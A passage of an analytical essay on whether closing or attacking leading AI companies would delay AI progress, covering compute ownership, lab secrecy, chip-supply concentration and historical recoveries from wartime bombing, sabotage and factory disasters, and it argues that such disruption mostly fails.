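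AI differs from this case because a finished model is a large computer file, as Situational Awareness' *Lock down the labs* emphasises. An exact copy works as well as the original on suitable hardware, and people can use it without knowing how the model was trained. Software for training models can also be copied exactly, and it contains some of the engineering knowledge that would otherwise stay in people's heads. For example, several groups have built large language models with Megatron-LM, an Nvidia program that divides training among many chips.

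However, having a copy of today's model doesn't give a developer the ability to train a better one. That takes judgement about which results from small experiments will hold at a larger scale, which data to use and what to do when a run goes wrong. Llama 3's training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, according to Meta's 2024 report. The report makes some of that experience explicit, but a new team would still have to learn how to respond to its own problems. This part of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument does apply to AI.

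An AI team can probably relearn such skills faster than a team of weapons designers, because it can run experiments every day and see the results. xAI started in 2023 and had a model close to the frontier by early 2025, although many of its founders had learned their skills at other AI companies. Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. A company with enough chips can apparently make up for some missing know-how by using more compute.

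Uninvention also requires everyone to stop for long enough that the experts retire without training anyone. When one AI company closes, other developers keep using the same skills and teaching them to new staff. The nuclear argument therefore shows that a worldwide halt might become harder to reverse over time, but it gives little reason to expect a long delay when one company closes.

### Secrecy at the leading laboratories

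Leading developers now publish less about how they build their best models. Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the most advanced models are the least transparent, and that their developers disclose little about how they train them.

John Ioannidis of Stanford and his colleagues examined the publications of 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion. More than half had never taken a leading role in a scientific paper, according to the Chinese news report *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026). OpenAI accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the citations in the study, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now describe their work. It also excludes public companies such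 as Google and Meta.

Companies have commercial reasons for this. The researcher Nur Ahmed explained in the same report that a drug company can publish a finding and protect it with a patent, but an AI company usually gains little from disclosure. Google patented parts of the transformer but earns nothing from the rivals that use it. Worries about trade secrets also affect outside safety testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have sought considerable control over what independent evaluators may publish about their models, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

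Secrecy weakens the knowledge premise in one respect, because the more methods a company keeps to itself, the more knowledge the field loses if that company closes. But rivals that can't read about a method have to work it out themselves. This can slow the field down, although it can also make the field less dependent on any one developer, since several companies end up understanding the method independently. Merton similarly thought that duplicated work in science protects a field against missing or forgetting a discovery.

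Open-weight models still lag by only a few months despite the decline in publication, so secrecy has not yet opened a large gap between released models. Secrecy may matter more for unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the debate inside the two companies includes whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Rivals could not train on the outputs of such a model and might not know what it had shown to be possible. They would depend mainly on their own research and on people who had worked with the model.

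## How computing power is spread and replaced

Rivals that have worked out a leader's methods still need chips to use them. Yudkowsky's second premise is that they would buy the chips a lost company would have used. A reader of *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* objected that the machines might be harder to replace than the people. Both claims depend partly on who has the world's AI chips, how many more are coming, and how easily work can move from one data centre to another.

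### Who owns AI chips and who uses them

Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents. One unit is the peak speed of an H100, an Nvidia chip that was the standard for AI work in 2023. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some had not yet been installed. About 16 million were running if chips start work three months after they are sold, or about 12 million if they take six months.

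A few American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers because of the enormous scale of their data centres, held 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from Epoch AI's estimate of 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* found that Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. About three-quarters of Google's share comes from TPUs, chips it designs itself, while the other hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia.

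Frontier AI developers often rent their computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory can use their parent companies' chips, but they share them with advertising, video recommendations and, at Google, outside customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much computing power each developer was using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The last column below shows each estimate as a share of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running.

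| Developer | Compute in use (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 4% |

The five together used about 38 per cent of the world's running compute, or about half if only 12 million units were running. Smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, and researchers in fields such as biology and robotics probably use much of the rest. A frontier developer that lost chips could in principle outbid some of these users for theirs, but many of those chips are probably older or scattered in small groups, which makes them less useful for training large models.

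The reserve of compute outside the leading AI companies may not last. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent in five. A developer that lost chips would then find few to rent outside the leading companies, and losing either OpenAI or Anthropic would affect a much larger part of the field.

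It is harder to say how compute is divided between countries. American companies own at least the hyperscalers' 71 per cent, but their chips can be anywhere in the world. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that about 75 per cent of the computing power in its dataset was located in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The dataset covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity, so these shares are rough, but they suggest that compute is spread across many more companies than countries.

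### How fast the stock grows

The computing power that chip companies sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Total capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, close to the rate assumed in the earlier example of a lost share of compute. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second quarter and more than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025.

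Hyperscalers pay for most of this growth. Their spending on buildings and equipment, not all of which is for AI, rose from $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI projects that it will reach $770 billion for all of 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

The hyperscalers may not be able to keep up their spending on compute. It already takes most of their operating profits, and Epoch AI thinks it could keep pace with the leading developers' past growth only if AI greatly sped up the economy. Slower growth would weaken the argument that disruption is futile, because lost compute would take longer to replace. Recovering from a 5 per cent loss takes about 20 days when the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, and about 46 days when it grows 1.5-fold.

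### How work moves between data centres

A company can serve a model to customers from any data centre with suitable chips by copying the model's file there, starting the software and redirecting customers' requests. Cloud companies routinely do something similar with ordinary services. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan (2026, *Iran's revenge*) that Amazon has generally arranged its services so that losing one data centre would matter little. Others nearby take over its work, as they already do every day to balance the load.

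Training is harder to move. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections to one another. A developer therefore needs a large connected group of chips and can't easily use spare ones scattered across many sites. The owner of such a group is probably using it for something else.

Developers protect the work already done by saving copies of a training run at regular intervals. These copies, called checkpoints, hold the model's parameters and everything else the software needs to resume. After a failure, the developer loads the latest checkpoint and repeats only the work done since then. Computer scientists have a standard approximation for how often to save:

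best interval = √(2 × C × M)

where C is the time it takes to save a copy and M is the average time between failures. Meta's Llama 3 run, with its 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, failed about once every three hours. If saving took one minute, which is only an assumption, the best interval would be about 19 minutes. Each failure would then destroy about ten minutes of work on average, and saving and repeated work together would use up about a tenth of the time. Meta reported that its machines spent more than 90 per cent of the run on useful training.

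Those were mostly faults in individual parts, which engineers could replace or work around. If a developer lost a whole data centre, its delay would be roughly

delay to the run = A + W

where A is the age of the newest copy stored somewhere else and W is the wait for another group of machines. A might be minutes or days. W could be months if every large group is busy. A checkpoint therefore saves the developer from repeating months of finished training, but it does nothing to shorten the wait.

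A developer that loses chips can resume research sooner by taking chips from its other work. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving customers. If it had lost 5 per cent of its chips, it could have protected its research by cutting the compute for customers by 10 per cent, though this would have meant slower service or lower sales. In 2024, it used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. Many experiments need fewer chips than a final run, so they are easier to run on whatever chips are available.

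Software can also delay a move, because programs written for Nvidia's chips may need a lot of work before they run well on Google's or Amazon's. Data residency laws prevent some customers, such as banks, hospitals and government agencies, from moving certain data out of the country.

There isn't much spare capacity either. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, a rise Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that suddenly needed replacement chips would have to outbid someone already using them.

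### Companies that close and chips that are destroyed

Losing a company and losing its machines affect the supply of compute differently, but people who make the futility argument often treat them as the same thing.

When an AI company closes, the chips it used still work. Most of the chips OpenAI and Anthropic use belong to cloud companies, which would look for another customer. Even competitors may rent chips to each other. In 2026, SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic a whole data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. The first data centre alone had about a quarter as much compute as Anthropic had been using a few months earlier. Anthropic didn't have to wait for those chips to be made.

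Both companies wanted that deal. A sudden closure would be messier, since creditors might argue over contracts and the new tenant would have to adapt its software. Cloud companies would also lose the customer's money. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, and Amazon (2026) told investors that OpenAI had added $100 billion over eight years to an existing commitment of $38 billion. If other companies couldn't afford to replace such a customer, cloud companies would order fewer chips and the world's stock would grow more slowly. Cloud companies would probably have found other buyers in 2026, when prices were rising, but they might not if investors lost confidence in AI.

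Destroyed chips can't go to a rival, so the field loses them until factories make new ones. If factories have spare capacity, they can make extra chips to replace those lost. If they are already producing as many as they can, the owner can get replacements sooner only by taking another customer's place in the queue. The owner may recover quickly by paying more, but the field as a whole is still short of the same number of chips.

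Installation adds to the delay. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to get new hardware working after delivery, and by the end of that year it needed only weeks. Both figures are for a finished building with power and cooling. If those are gone as well, the owner has to rebuild them or find space elsewhere.

The objection that a leader's skill is hard to replace applies mainly to closures, because a developer that loses machines but keeps its staff still has the skill. Yudkowsky's premise about Nvidia's customers also applies only to closures. His point that one data centre is a small part of the total is true of any single site today, but it is little help in estimating how soon the owner could replace that site.

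### The concentration of chip production

The argument for redundancy is weakest for chip production. Many companies use AI chips, but very few can design and make the most advanced ones, and a new competitor would need years and a great deal of money to join them.

Compute governance is the study of how governments could oversee AI through its hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Large groups of chips use so much power and space that they are hard to hide. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can refuse to supply them, which is not possible with ideas once they are published. Officials can count chips and estimate how much training they allow. Finally, few companies produce chips, so a government can regulate those companies without having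 to find every buyer.

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It can enforce the rules largely through companies that obey its laws or depend on American technology, but some chips still get through. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with smuggling, but trade records contain errors, so it isn't proof. The gap of about $3 billion is also only 2 per cent of what the hyperscalers spent in the first quarter of 2026.

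A treaty limiting AI training would need a way to check that countries were complying. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training and that developers keep a log of each large run. Inspectors could compare the two. They would also track new chips from the manufacturer to the buyer, so that nobody could build up a large undeclared stock. This tracking would be close to impossible if there were hundreds of manufacturers.

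Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of AI ability, so a rule based on a fixed number of chips becomes less effective over time. Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed rules on compute could threaten privacy and give too much power to whoever controls the hardware.

Developers who depend on the same suppliers aren't fully independent of one another, which is a problem for the futility argument. Having ten developers provides redundancy if one of them closes, but much less if a war, an earthquake or a trade restriction interrupts the supply to all ten. The delay could then be longer than the time the runner-up would need to catch up with the leader. Google's and Amazon's own chip designs reduce the field's dependence on Nvidia, but a second design helps only if someone has the capacity to manufacture it.

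Even a long interruption to chip production would not stop AI development. The chips already in data centres would keep running, and Epoch AI points out that companies can research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. Progress would slow, perhaps a great deal, because growth in compute has driven much of it. Fires and earthquakes have usually stopped individual chip plants for weeks or months. The concentration of production therefore disproves the broad claim that every part of the industry has a substitute. It does not disprove the narrower claim that the field could lose any one developer and carry on.

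### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

In early March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon because the company supported the American military. Further strikes followed later in March and in early April.

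The disruption quickly affected customers in the Gulf. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) lists three large Emirati banks, the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, and Careem, an app for taxis and food delivery. Customers bound by data residency laws had to wait, but Amazon Web Services (AWS) advised everyone else to move to other regions, and many did. EnterpriseAM, a business news site and AWS customer, reported that Careem, Alaan, Hubpay and others were working again. It had got its own website back by moving to another AWS region and restoring the missing data by hand.

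Christian describes the disruption as regional and global, while Chan calls it localised and limited, unlike earlier software faults that took down AWS services around the world. Chan was writing only days after the first strikes, before the later ones. But the companies Christian names all operate in the Gulf, which fits Chan's description better.

The repairs have taken much longer than the move. In the spring, Amazon expected them to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, and it stopped billing customers in the affected regions. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reported that the risk of new strikes and a shortage of chips might prolong the work.

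On 15 September, six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of its three zones in the Emirates. A zone is a group of one or more data centres that normally backs up the others in its region. The damage affected several zones, more than AWS had designed its services to withstand. Most Bahrain customers had moved before the region became unavailable in April, but AWS could not recover data that the others had stored only there, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. The company was replacing equipment and said it would next report on Bahrain in early 2027.

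The strikes have had no visible effect on the pace of AI development. They disrupted banking, payments and deliveries, but no frontier developer is known to have lost a training run. Amazon reported that AWS sales rose 37 per cent in the second quarter, their fastest growth in 18 quarters. The value of Amazon's property and equipment grew by about $40 billion in the quarter when the strikes began, so even a billion-dollar loss would be hard to see in its accounts. The company still planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure.

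This supports the claim that the field can absorb the loss of a few data centres, but it's a weak test of what would happen to a developer that lost the machines it trained on, because these sites seem to have had little to do with frontier AI. The Gulf's AI plans may suffer more. The Emirates are reconsidering the design of a large AI data-centre project, and The Times of Israel reports that they may spread it over several places and put parts of it underground. That would probably make the project slower and more expensive to build, but harder to disrupt.

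### Sabotage in Berlin and Amsterdam

On 3 January 2026, arsonists cut the power to about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses in south-west Berlin. The grid operator reconnected roughly 10,000 of the households within a day, but most waited until 7 January, in the city's longest blackout since the Second World War. An anarchist group calling itself the Volcano Group claimed responsibility. Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* reports that the group's statement attacked fossil fuels and the energy that AI and other digital technologies use. The statement was not based on a fear that AI would cause human extinction.

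There is no sign that the blackout delayed any AI developer. It instead harmed residents in the middle of winter. The group later said it regretted the effect on ordinary Berliners and would have chosen a warmer time of year had it known the consequences. Berlin's mayor called the attack terrorism, and federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation. The city's energy senator wanted the authorities to publish less about infrastructure.

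In Amsterdam, activists from the environmental group Extinction Rebellion vandalised a site where the British company Pure Data Centres Group is building a data centre. They objected to its use of electricity and water and to AI's effects on jobs and artists. The developer said the foundations were undamaged, the schedule had not changed and it planned to sue, according to the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal, citing The Register. The developer has a commercial reason to play down any damage, but no one has reported a delay.

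The finished data centre would have a capacity of 78 megawatts. OpenAI's capacity grew by 1,300 megawatts in 2025. Even if Pure Data Centres had intended all 78 megawatts for AI and then abandoned the project, the loss would have equalled about three weeks of OpenAI's growth.

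## How industries have recovered from attacks and disasters

The attacks in Berlin and Amsterdam did little damage compared with the size of the AI industry, and Amazon is still repairing its data centres in the Gulf. Older cases are more useful for studying recovery, because in some of them an attack or accident shut down a large part of an industry and investigators could later read the industry's own records.

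### German ball bearings in 1943

Ball bearings let the moving parts of engines, vehicles and guns turn with little friction, so nearly every German weapon contained some. American planners believed that destroying the factories that made them would have a cascading effect on Germany's ability to fight, according to the National WWII Museum's *"Black Thursday" October 14, 1943*. The industry was also unusually concentrated, with about half of its output coming from plants around one town, Schweinfurt.

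About 200 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt, which made roughly half of Germany's ball bearings, on 17 August 1943. In September the town's output was 35 per cent of its pre-raid level, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945). If factories elsewhere carried on as before, Germany lost about a third of its ball-bearing production. A second raid on 14 October again did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers. They could not sustain such losses and did not attack the town again for four months.

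The Survey found no evidence that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production. Manufacturers drew on their substantial stocks of bearings, and engineers redesigned equipment to take other types of bearing. The government gave one official unlimited priority for workers and materials, and he moved production to scattered sites. He could reuse many of the old machines because the bombs had damaged the buildings much more than the machines inside. Germany also imported about a tenth of its bearings directly from Sweden.

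These responses reinforce one another. Suppose that an industry holds S months' worth of a component, that factories still make a share q of the normal supply, and that users can't manage with less than a share e. The stock then lasts

S / (e − q) months

An industry with three months of stock and two-thirds of its normal production can meet normal demand for nine months. The stock lasts almost two years if users can manage with 80 per cent of their normal supply, and it never runs out if they can manage with two-thirds. The three months are only an illustration, but the calculation shows why a modest cut in use can help more than a large stockpile.

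The bearing industry took much longer to recover. After further attacks in 1944, its output did not return to its earlier level until that autumn, about a year after the first raid, although the weapons factories it supplied were hardly affected. The futility argument concerns the final product, which for AI is a new capability. The time it takes to rebuild one site or supplier is therefore a poor measure of how long the field is delayed.

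The case is less conclusive than it looks because the attackers stopped. The official American history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, reports the Survey's opinion that the shortage might have become critical if the Americans had followed up the two raids of 1943. Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, said after the war that continuous attacks would have brought arms production to a standstill within four months. Nobody can test either prediction, and Speer's officials had just found that German industry could do without many of its bearings.

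Allied analysts also badly overestimated the damage. They thought the October raid had destroyed more than half of Germany's capacity to make bearings, when it had damaged about 10 per cent of the machines. They made the same mistake with aircraft, estimating that Germany built 655 single-engine fighters a month in the first half of 1944, when the true figure was 1,581. A private person trying to guess how much an attack would delay an industry knows far less than these analysts, who were professionals with aerial photographs.

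The aircraft industry recovered even faster than the bearing plants. In February 1944 Allied bombers damaged or destroyed 75 per cent of the buildings in plants that made 90 per cent of Germany's aircraft. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* estimates that Germany lost about two months of production. Lighter raids in 1943 had led to a loss of three months, but the 1944 loss was smaller because manufacturers had begun to disperse in the meantime. One large factory in Augsburg lost about thirty buildings and resumed full production in little more than a month. John Kenneth Galbraith, an economist and a director of the Survey, later wrote in Outlook India that the attacks on ball-bearing and aircraft plants had been "sadly useless".

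Germany lost hundreds of aircraft to Allied bombing when it badly needed them. Dispersing its factories wasted effort and made them depend on railways, which the Allies later bombed. An industry can therefore suffer serious losses from an attack even if it keeps up its output. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey points out that Germany had plenty of slack. Many factories worked a single shift, and managers could replace a wrecked machine with an idle one.

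### Olson's account of substitution

As Mark Harrison recounts in a column for VoxEU, the American economist Mancur Olson argued in a 1962 article and a 1963 book, *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage*, that the planners had made a general mistake. They had classed certain goods as essential and assumed that production would stop without them. But most goods have many uses, and only some are essential. In Olson's words, it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury". Germany put ball bearings into many machines in which plain bearings would have worked. When supplies fell, it kept the ball bearings for the machines that needed them.

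Economists of the time often used models in which each product needs a fixed amount of each input. In such a model, a 30 per cent cut in one input reduces the output of everything made from it by 30 per cent. Olson objected that the model produces this result only because it rules out substitution.

His main example was British food. Before the Second World War, Britain imported nearly two-thirds of its calories, and German submarines tried to cut off the supply. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half their rate in the first months of the war. Yet calories per person stayed about the same, because farmers grew more and people gave up imported luxuries. Some countries that had been almost self-sufficient did worse, because they were poorer and had fewer luxuries to give up, or because their markets worked too badly to move food to where people needed it.

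By the same reasoning, a shortage of AI chips would affect the least valuable uses, such as some advertising, before frontier research. Harrison adds that attacks make people angry, and angry people accept substitutes they would refuse in peacetime.

Olson expected substitution to defeat disruption mainly when the economy was rich and the interruption was only partial, so that enough remained for essential uses. Econlib's *War and the Economic Concept of Substitution* also acknowledges that substitutes usually cost more or reduce output. The theory is also hard to use for prediction, because engineers often discover how well they can manage without something only when they have to. This is a reason to doubt both claims that an input is indispensable and confident claims that a substitute will be found.

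### The campaign against German fuel

The bombing of Germany's fuel supply in 1944 and 1945 is the main evidence that industries do not always recover quickly. Germany had little oil of its own and depended on plants that made synthetic fuel. When the attacks began in May 1944, these plants were producing 316,000 tons a month. They produced 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September.

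The Germans again appointed an official with overriding powers, who used as many as 350,000 people to repair, rebuild and disperse the plants. Leuna, the largest plant, stopped after a raid on 12 May and was partly working again about ten days later. After a raid in July it restarted in two days. But bombers attacked Leuna 22 times in all, and its output averaged 9 per cent of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war.

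| | Ball bearings | Aircraft | Synthetic fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest output | 35% of normal at Schweinfurt | Fell for some months in 1943, then rose | About 5% of normal |
| Follow-up | None for four months after October 1943 | Ended in spring 1944 | Continued for about a year |
| Main response | Stocks, redesign, dispersal | Spare capacity, dispersal | Repair |
| Effect on the war effort | None that the Survey could measure | Temporary loss of aircraft | Severe |

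The Allies dropped about 12,000 tons of bombs on the whole German bearing industry and more than 18,000 tons on the Leuna synthetic fuel plant alone. They could do this only because they had already defeated the German air force, and because two of the world's richest states had devoted much of their industry to the war.

Fuel was also harder to replace. Synthetic fuel was itself a substitute for the oil that Germany lacked, and Germany lost its main alternative when the Soviet army took the Romanian oilfields in August 1944. Engineers can redesign a machine to use a plain bearing, but they can't redesign an army's tanks in a few months to run without fuel. The synthetic fuel plants were also too large and complex to split easily into small workshops. From May 1944 Germany used more fuel than it produced, and within six months it had almost exhausted its stocks. Its offensive that December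 depended on capturing Allied fuel, and many tank units ran out when they found none.

This shows that a modern economy cannot always work around a loss. It is weak evidence that a private attack on AI companies would succeed, because such an attacker has none of the means that made the campaign work and would probably be arrested after the first attempt. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey warned against assuming that what had worked or failed in Europe would do the same in other circumstances.

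### Bombed cities in Japan

People often cite the recovery of Japanese cities from wartime bombing as evidence that economies are resilient. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) studied 303 Japanese cities with more than 30,000 inhabitants each in 1925. American bombers attacked 66 cities, destroyed almost half of their buildings and killed about 300,000 people. Most of the other cities in the study were almost untouched, so their growth can be compared with that of the bombed cities.

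Davis and Weinstein tested whether the Japanese cities that shrank most because of wartime bombing grew fastest afterwards. In their model, 0 means that a city never regained its lost share of the population, and −1 means that it regained all of it. They estimated −1.05 for growth up to 1960. After they accounted for each city's growth before the war, the estimate was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965, so the typical city was back on its prewar path 15 to 20 years after the war. Public spending on reconstruction explained little of this recovery. Even Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb immediately killed about a fifth of the population, returned to its earlier trend.

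In a later study of 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, Davis and Weinstein found that a typical city even recovered the same industries it had before. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* found that homes and businesses in Hiroshima had returned to their pre-war pattern within five years. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reports that bombed cities in West Germany recovered much as Japanese ones did, while those in East Germany followed a different course. Allied bombers had hit cities in both, so what happened after the war probably mattered as well.

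The study is impressive evidence about cities, but it only weakly supports the claim that AI development would recover within months. The fifteen-year recovery is longer than the whole history of large language models. The study uses censuses taken several years apart, so it could not have detected a recovery within months. It also measures each city's share of the population, which a bombed city can regain while the country remains poorer than it would otherwise have been. Some of the growth came from people returning from elsewhere.

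Davis and Weinstein's preferred explanation doesn't transfer easily to software companies either. They argue that people returned to bombed cities because the good harbour, river or wide plain was still there. A software company has no such permanent advantage, so staff and customers who leave have little reason to return, though they may well continue the same work at another company.

### Machine-breaking in England

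The English machine-breakers objected to particular machines, whereas a bombing campaign tries to defeat a country. From 1811 to 1816, textile workers known as Luddites destroyed knitting frames in the Midlands, machines for finishing woollen cloth in Yorkshire and power looms in Lancashire. In 1830, farm labourers across southern England broke threshing machines in the Swing riots.

Many machine breakers did not want to abolish a technology. The historian Eric Hobsbawm argued in *The Machine Breakers* (1952) that workers often destroyed an employer's property to win better wages when trade unions were illegal, and he called this "collective bargaining by riot". The tactic sometimes won them better wages, but historians disagree about whether it slowed the spread of machines.

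The textile figures suggest that any delay was short. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) cites a contemporary count of the machines that Yorkshire's cloth finishers hated most. Between 1806 and 1817, a period that includes the attacks, the number of gig mills rose from 5 to 72 and the number of mechanical shears from 100 to 1,462. By a common estimate, Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,000 in 1820 and 100,000 in 1833, although rioters in Lancashire destroyed more than a thousand in 1826. The attacks did not stop the machines from spreading, though the numbers might have risen sooner without the violence.

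Other evidence points to a longer effect in some places. Adrian Randall, in *Before the Luddites* (1991), found that cloth workers in the west of England resisted machinery more successfully than those in Yorkshire, and that west of England manufacturers adopted it more slowly. Meanwhile, Yorkshire took a growing share of the trade. Resistance may have delayed machines in one region while production shifted to another. Under the futility argument, the same would happen among AI companies.

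The threshing machines are a better counterexample. Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not return on their old scale after the riots, and judged this the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century. But labour was cheap in the southern counties, so a threshing machine saved a farmer little money, and some farmers had never been keen on the machines. Factory owners who stood to make a fortune from a power loom behaved differently, and the companies that build frontier AI are much more like them.

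The government's attitude mattered too. Britain's Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the army sent thousands of soldiers to the affected counties, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Jeff Horn argues in *The Path Not Taken* (2006) that after the Revolution, French employers had less confidence that the state would protect them, and that fear of their workers made them slower to mechanise. If he is right, violence held back a technology most where the state seemed unable or unwilling to defend it.

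### The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

Huntingdon Life Sciences was a British company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other firms. In 1997 a television documentary showed some of its staff mistreating dogs, and two years later activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty to shut the company down. The campaign lasted about 15 years. Many supporters protested lawfully, but others threatened and harassed employees and people at firms that did business with the company. In February 2001 attackers beat Huntingdon's managing director, Brian Cass, outside his home.

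The company nearly collapsed. Its share price fell to almost nothing, and in early 2001 its British bank stopped lending to it. It survived because an American investor took over the loan and the British government considered its survival a matter of public interest. The Bank of England gave it an account, and the government provided insurance when the company could not buy any commercially. The company then moved its headquarters to the United States, and its sales roughly doubled between 2002 and 2008.

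The law became stricter as the campaign went on. Parliament created new offences in 2005 to protect animal research organisations. An American jury convicted six campaigners in 2006, and British courts later imprisoned others, some for many years. The campaign ended in 2014. Huntingdon bought an American competitor that year and later renamed itself Envigo.

The campaign against Huntingdon is the nearest precedent for a campaign of intimidation against a single technology company, and it suggests that such a company could be vulnerable, since Huntingdon might well have closed without help. But closing it would not have ended animal testing, because its customers could have sent the work to other laboratories. The number of scientific procedures on animals in Great Britain rose from about 2.7 million in 2000 to more than 4 million in 2012. Most of the rise came from breeding more genetically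 modified mice, so it is weak evidence about the kind of tests that Huntingdon did. Still, there is no sign that the campaign reduced animal research as a whole.

A leading AI company would probably be easier to rescue than Huntingdon was, because its investors are much richer and governments regard advanced AI as important to national security. Huntingdon also kept operating even though it couldn't offer its staff the pay or prestige of an AI laboratory.

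### Chip makers after earthquakes and fires

Chip plants are the closest peacetime comparison, because they make the hardware that AI depends on. Since 2011, several manufacturers have lost production to an earthquake or a fire and published the dates it resumed.

| Company and event | Production restarted | Output back to its earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Renesas, Japan, earthquake, March 2011 | After under 3 months | After about 6½ months |
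| SK Hynix, China, fire, September 2013 | Within days, in part | After about 4 months |
| Sony, Japan, earthquakes, April 2016 | After about 5 weeks | After about 3½ months |
| Asahi Kasei Microdevices, Japan, fire, October 2020 | Not within a year | Not within a year |
| Renesas, Japan, fire, March 2021 | After about 4 weeks | After just over 3 months |
| TSMC, Taiwan, earthquake, April 2024 | Within hours, in part | After about 3 days |

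Lost output is a better guide to delay than the date of full recovery. If production stops completely for *a* months, then climbs steadily and is back to normal *b* months after it stopped, the company has lost (*a* + *b*)/2 months of output. By this formula, Renesas lost between four and five months of output in 2011 and about two months in 2021. The 2011 figure is too high because Renesas made some of the same chips elsewhere, and the 2021 figure is too high if it did so then too.

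Renesas had unusual help repairing its plant after the 2011 earthquake. Car companies and equipment suppliers sent as many as 2,500 people a day, and Renesas restarted the plant earlier than it had first planned. The company supplied a large share of the world's microcontrollers for cars, and carmakers could not finish vehicles without them. Because Renesas was hard to replace, the loss was more serious for its customers, but they also had a reason to speed up the repair.

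TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's AI chips, recovered fastest. Taiwan has frequent earthquakes, and the company designs its buildings and procedures for them. It told investors that more than 70 per cent of its equipment was working again within ten hours of the earthquake, and it estimated its losses at about NT$3 billion, less than half a per cent of its sales that quarter. TSMC was well prepared, but the earthquake also did no serious damage to its plants, so this recovery can't be used to predict recovery from a worse one.

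Asahi Kasei Microdevices, by contrast, did not quickly reopen its plant after a fire. The company, whose products included specialised chips for audio equipment, turned to outside manufacturers, including Renesas. Some makers of audio equipment redesigned their products around a competitor's chips. This was the kind of substitution Olson described, but it took many of them a year or more.

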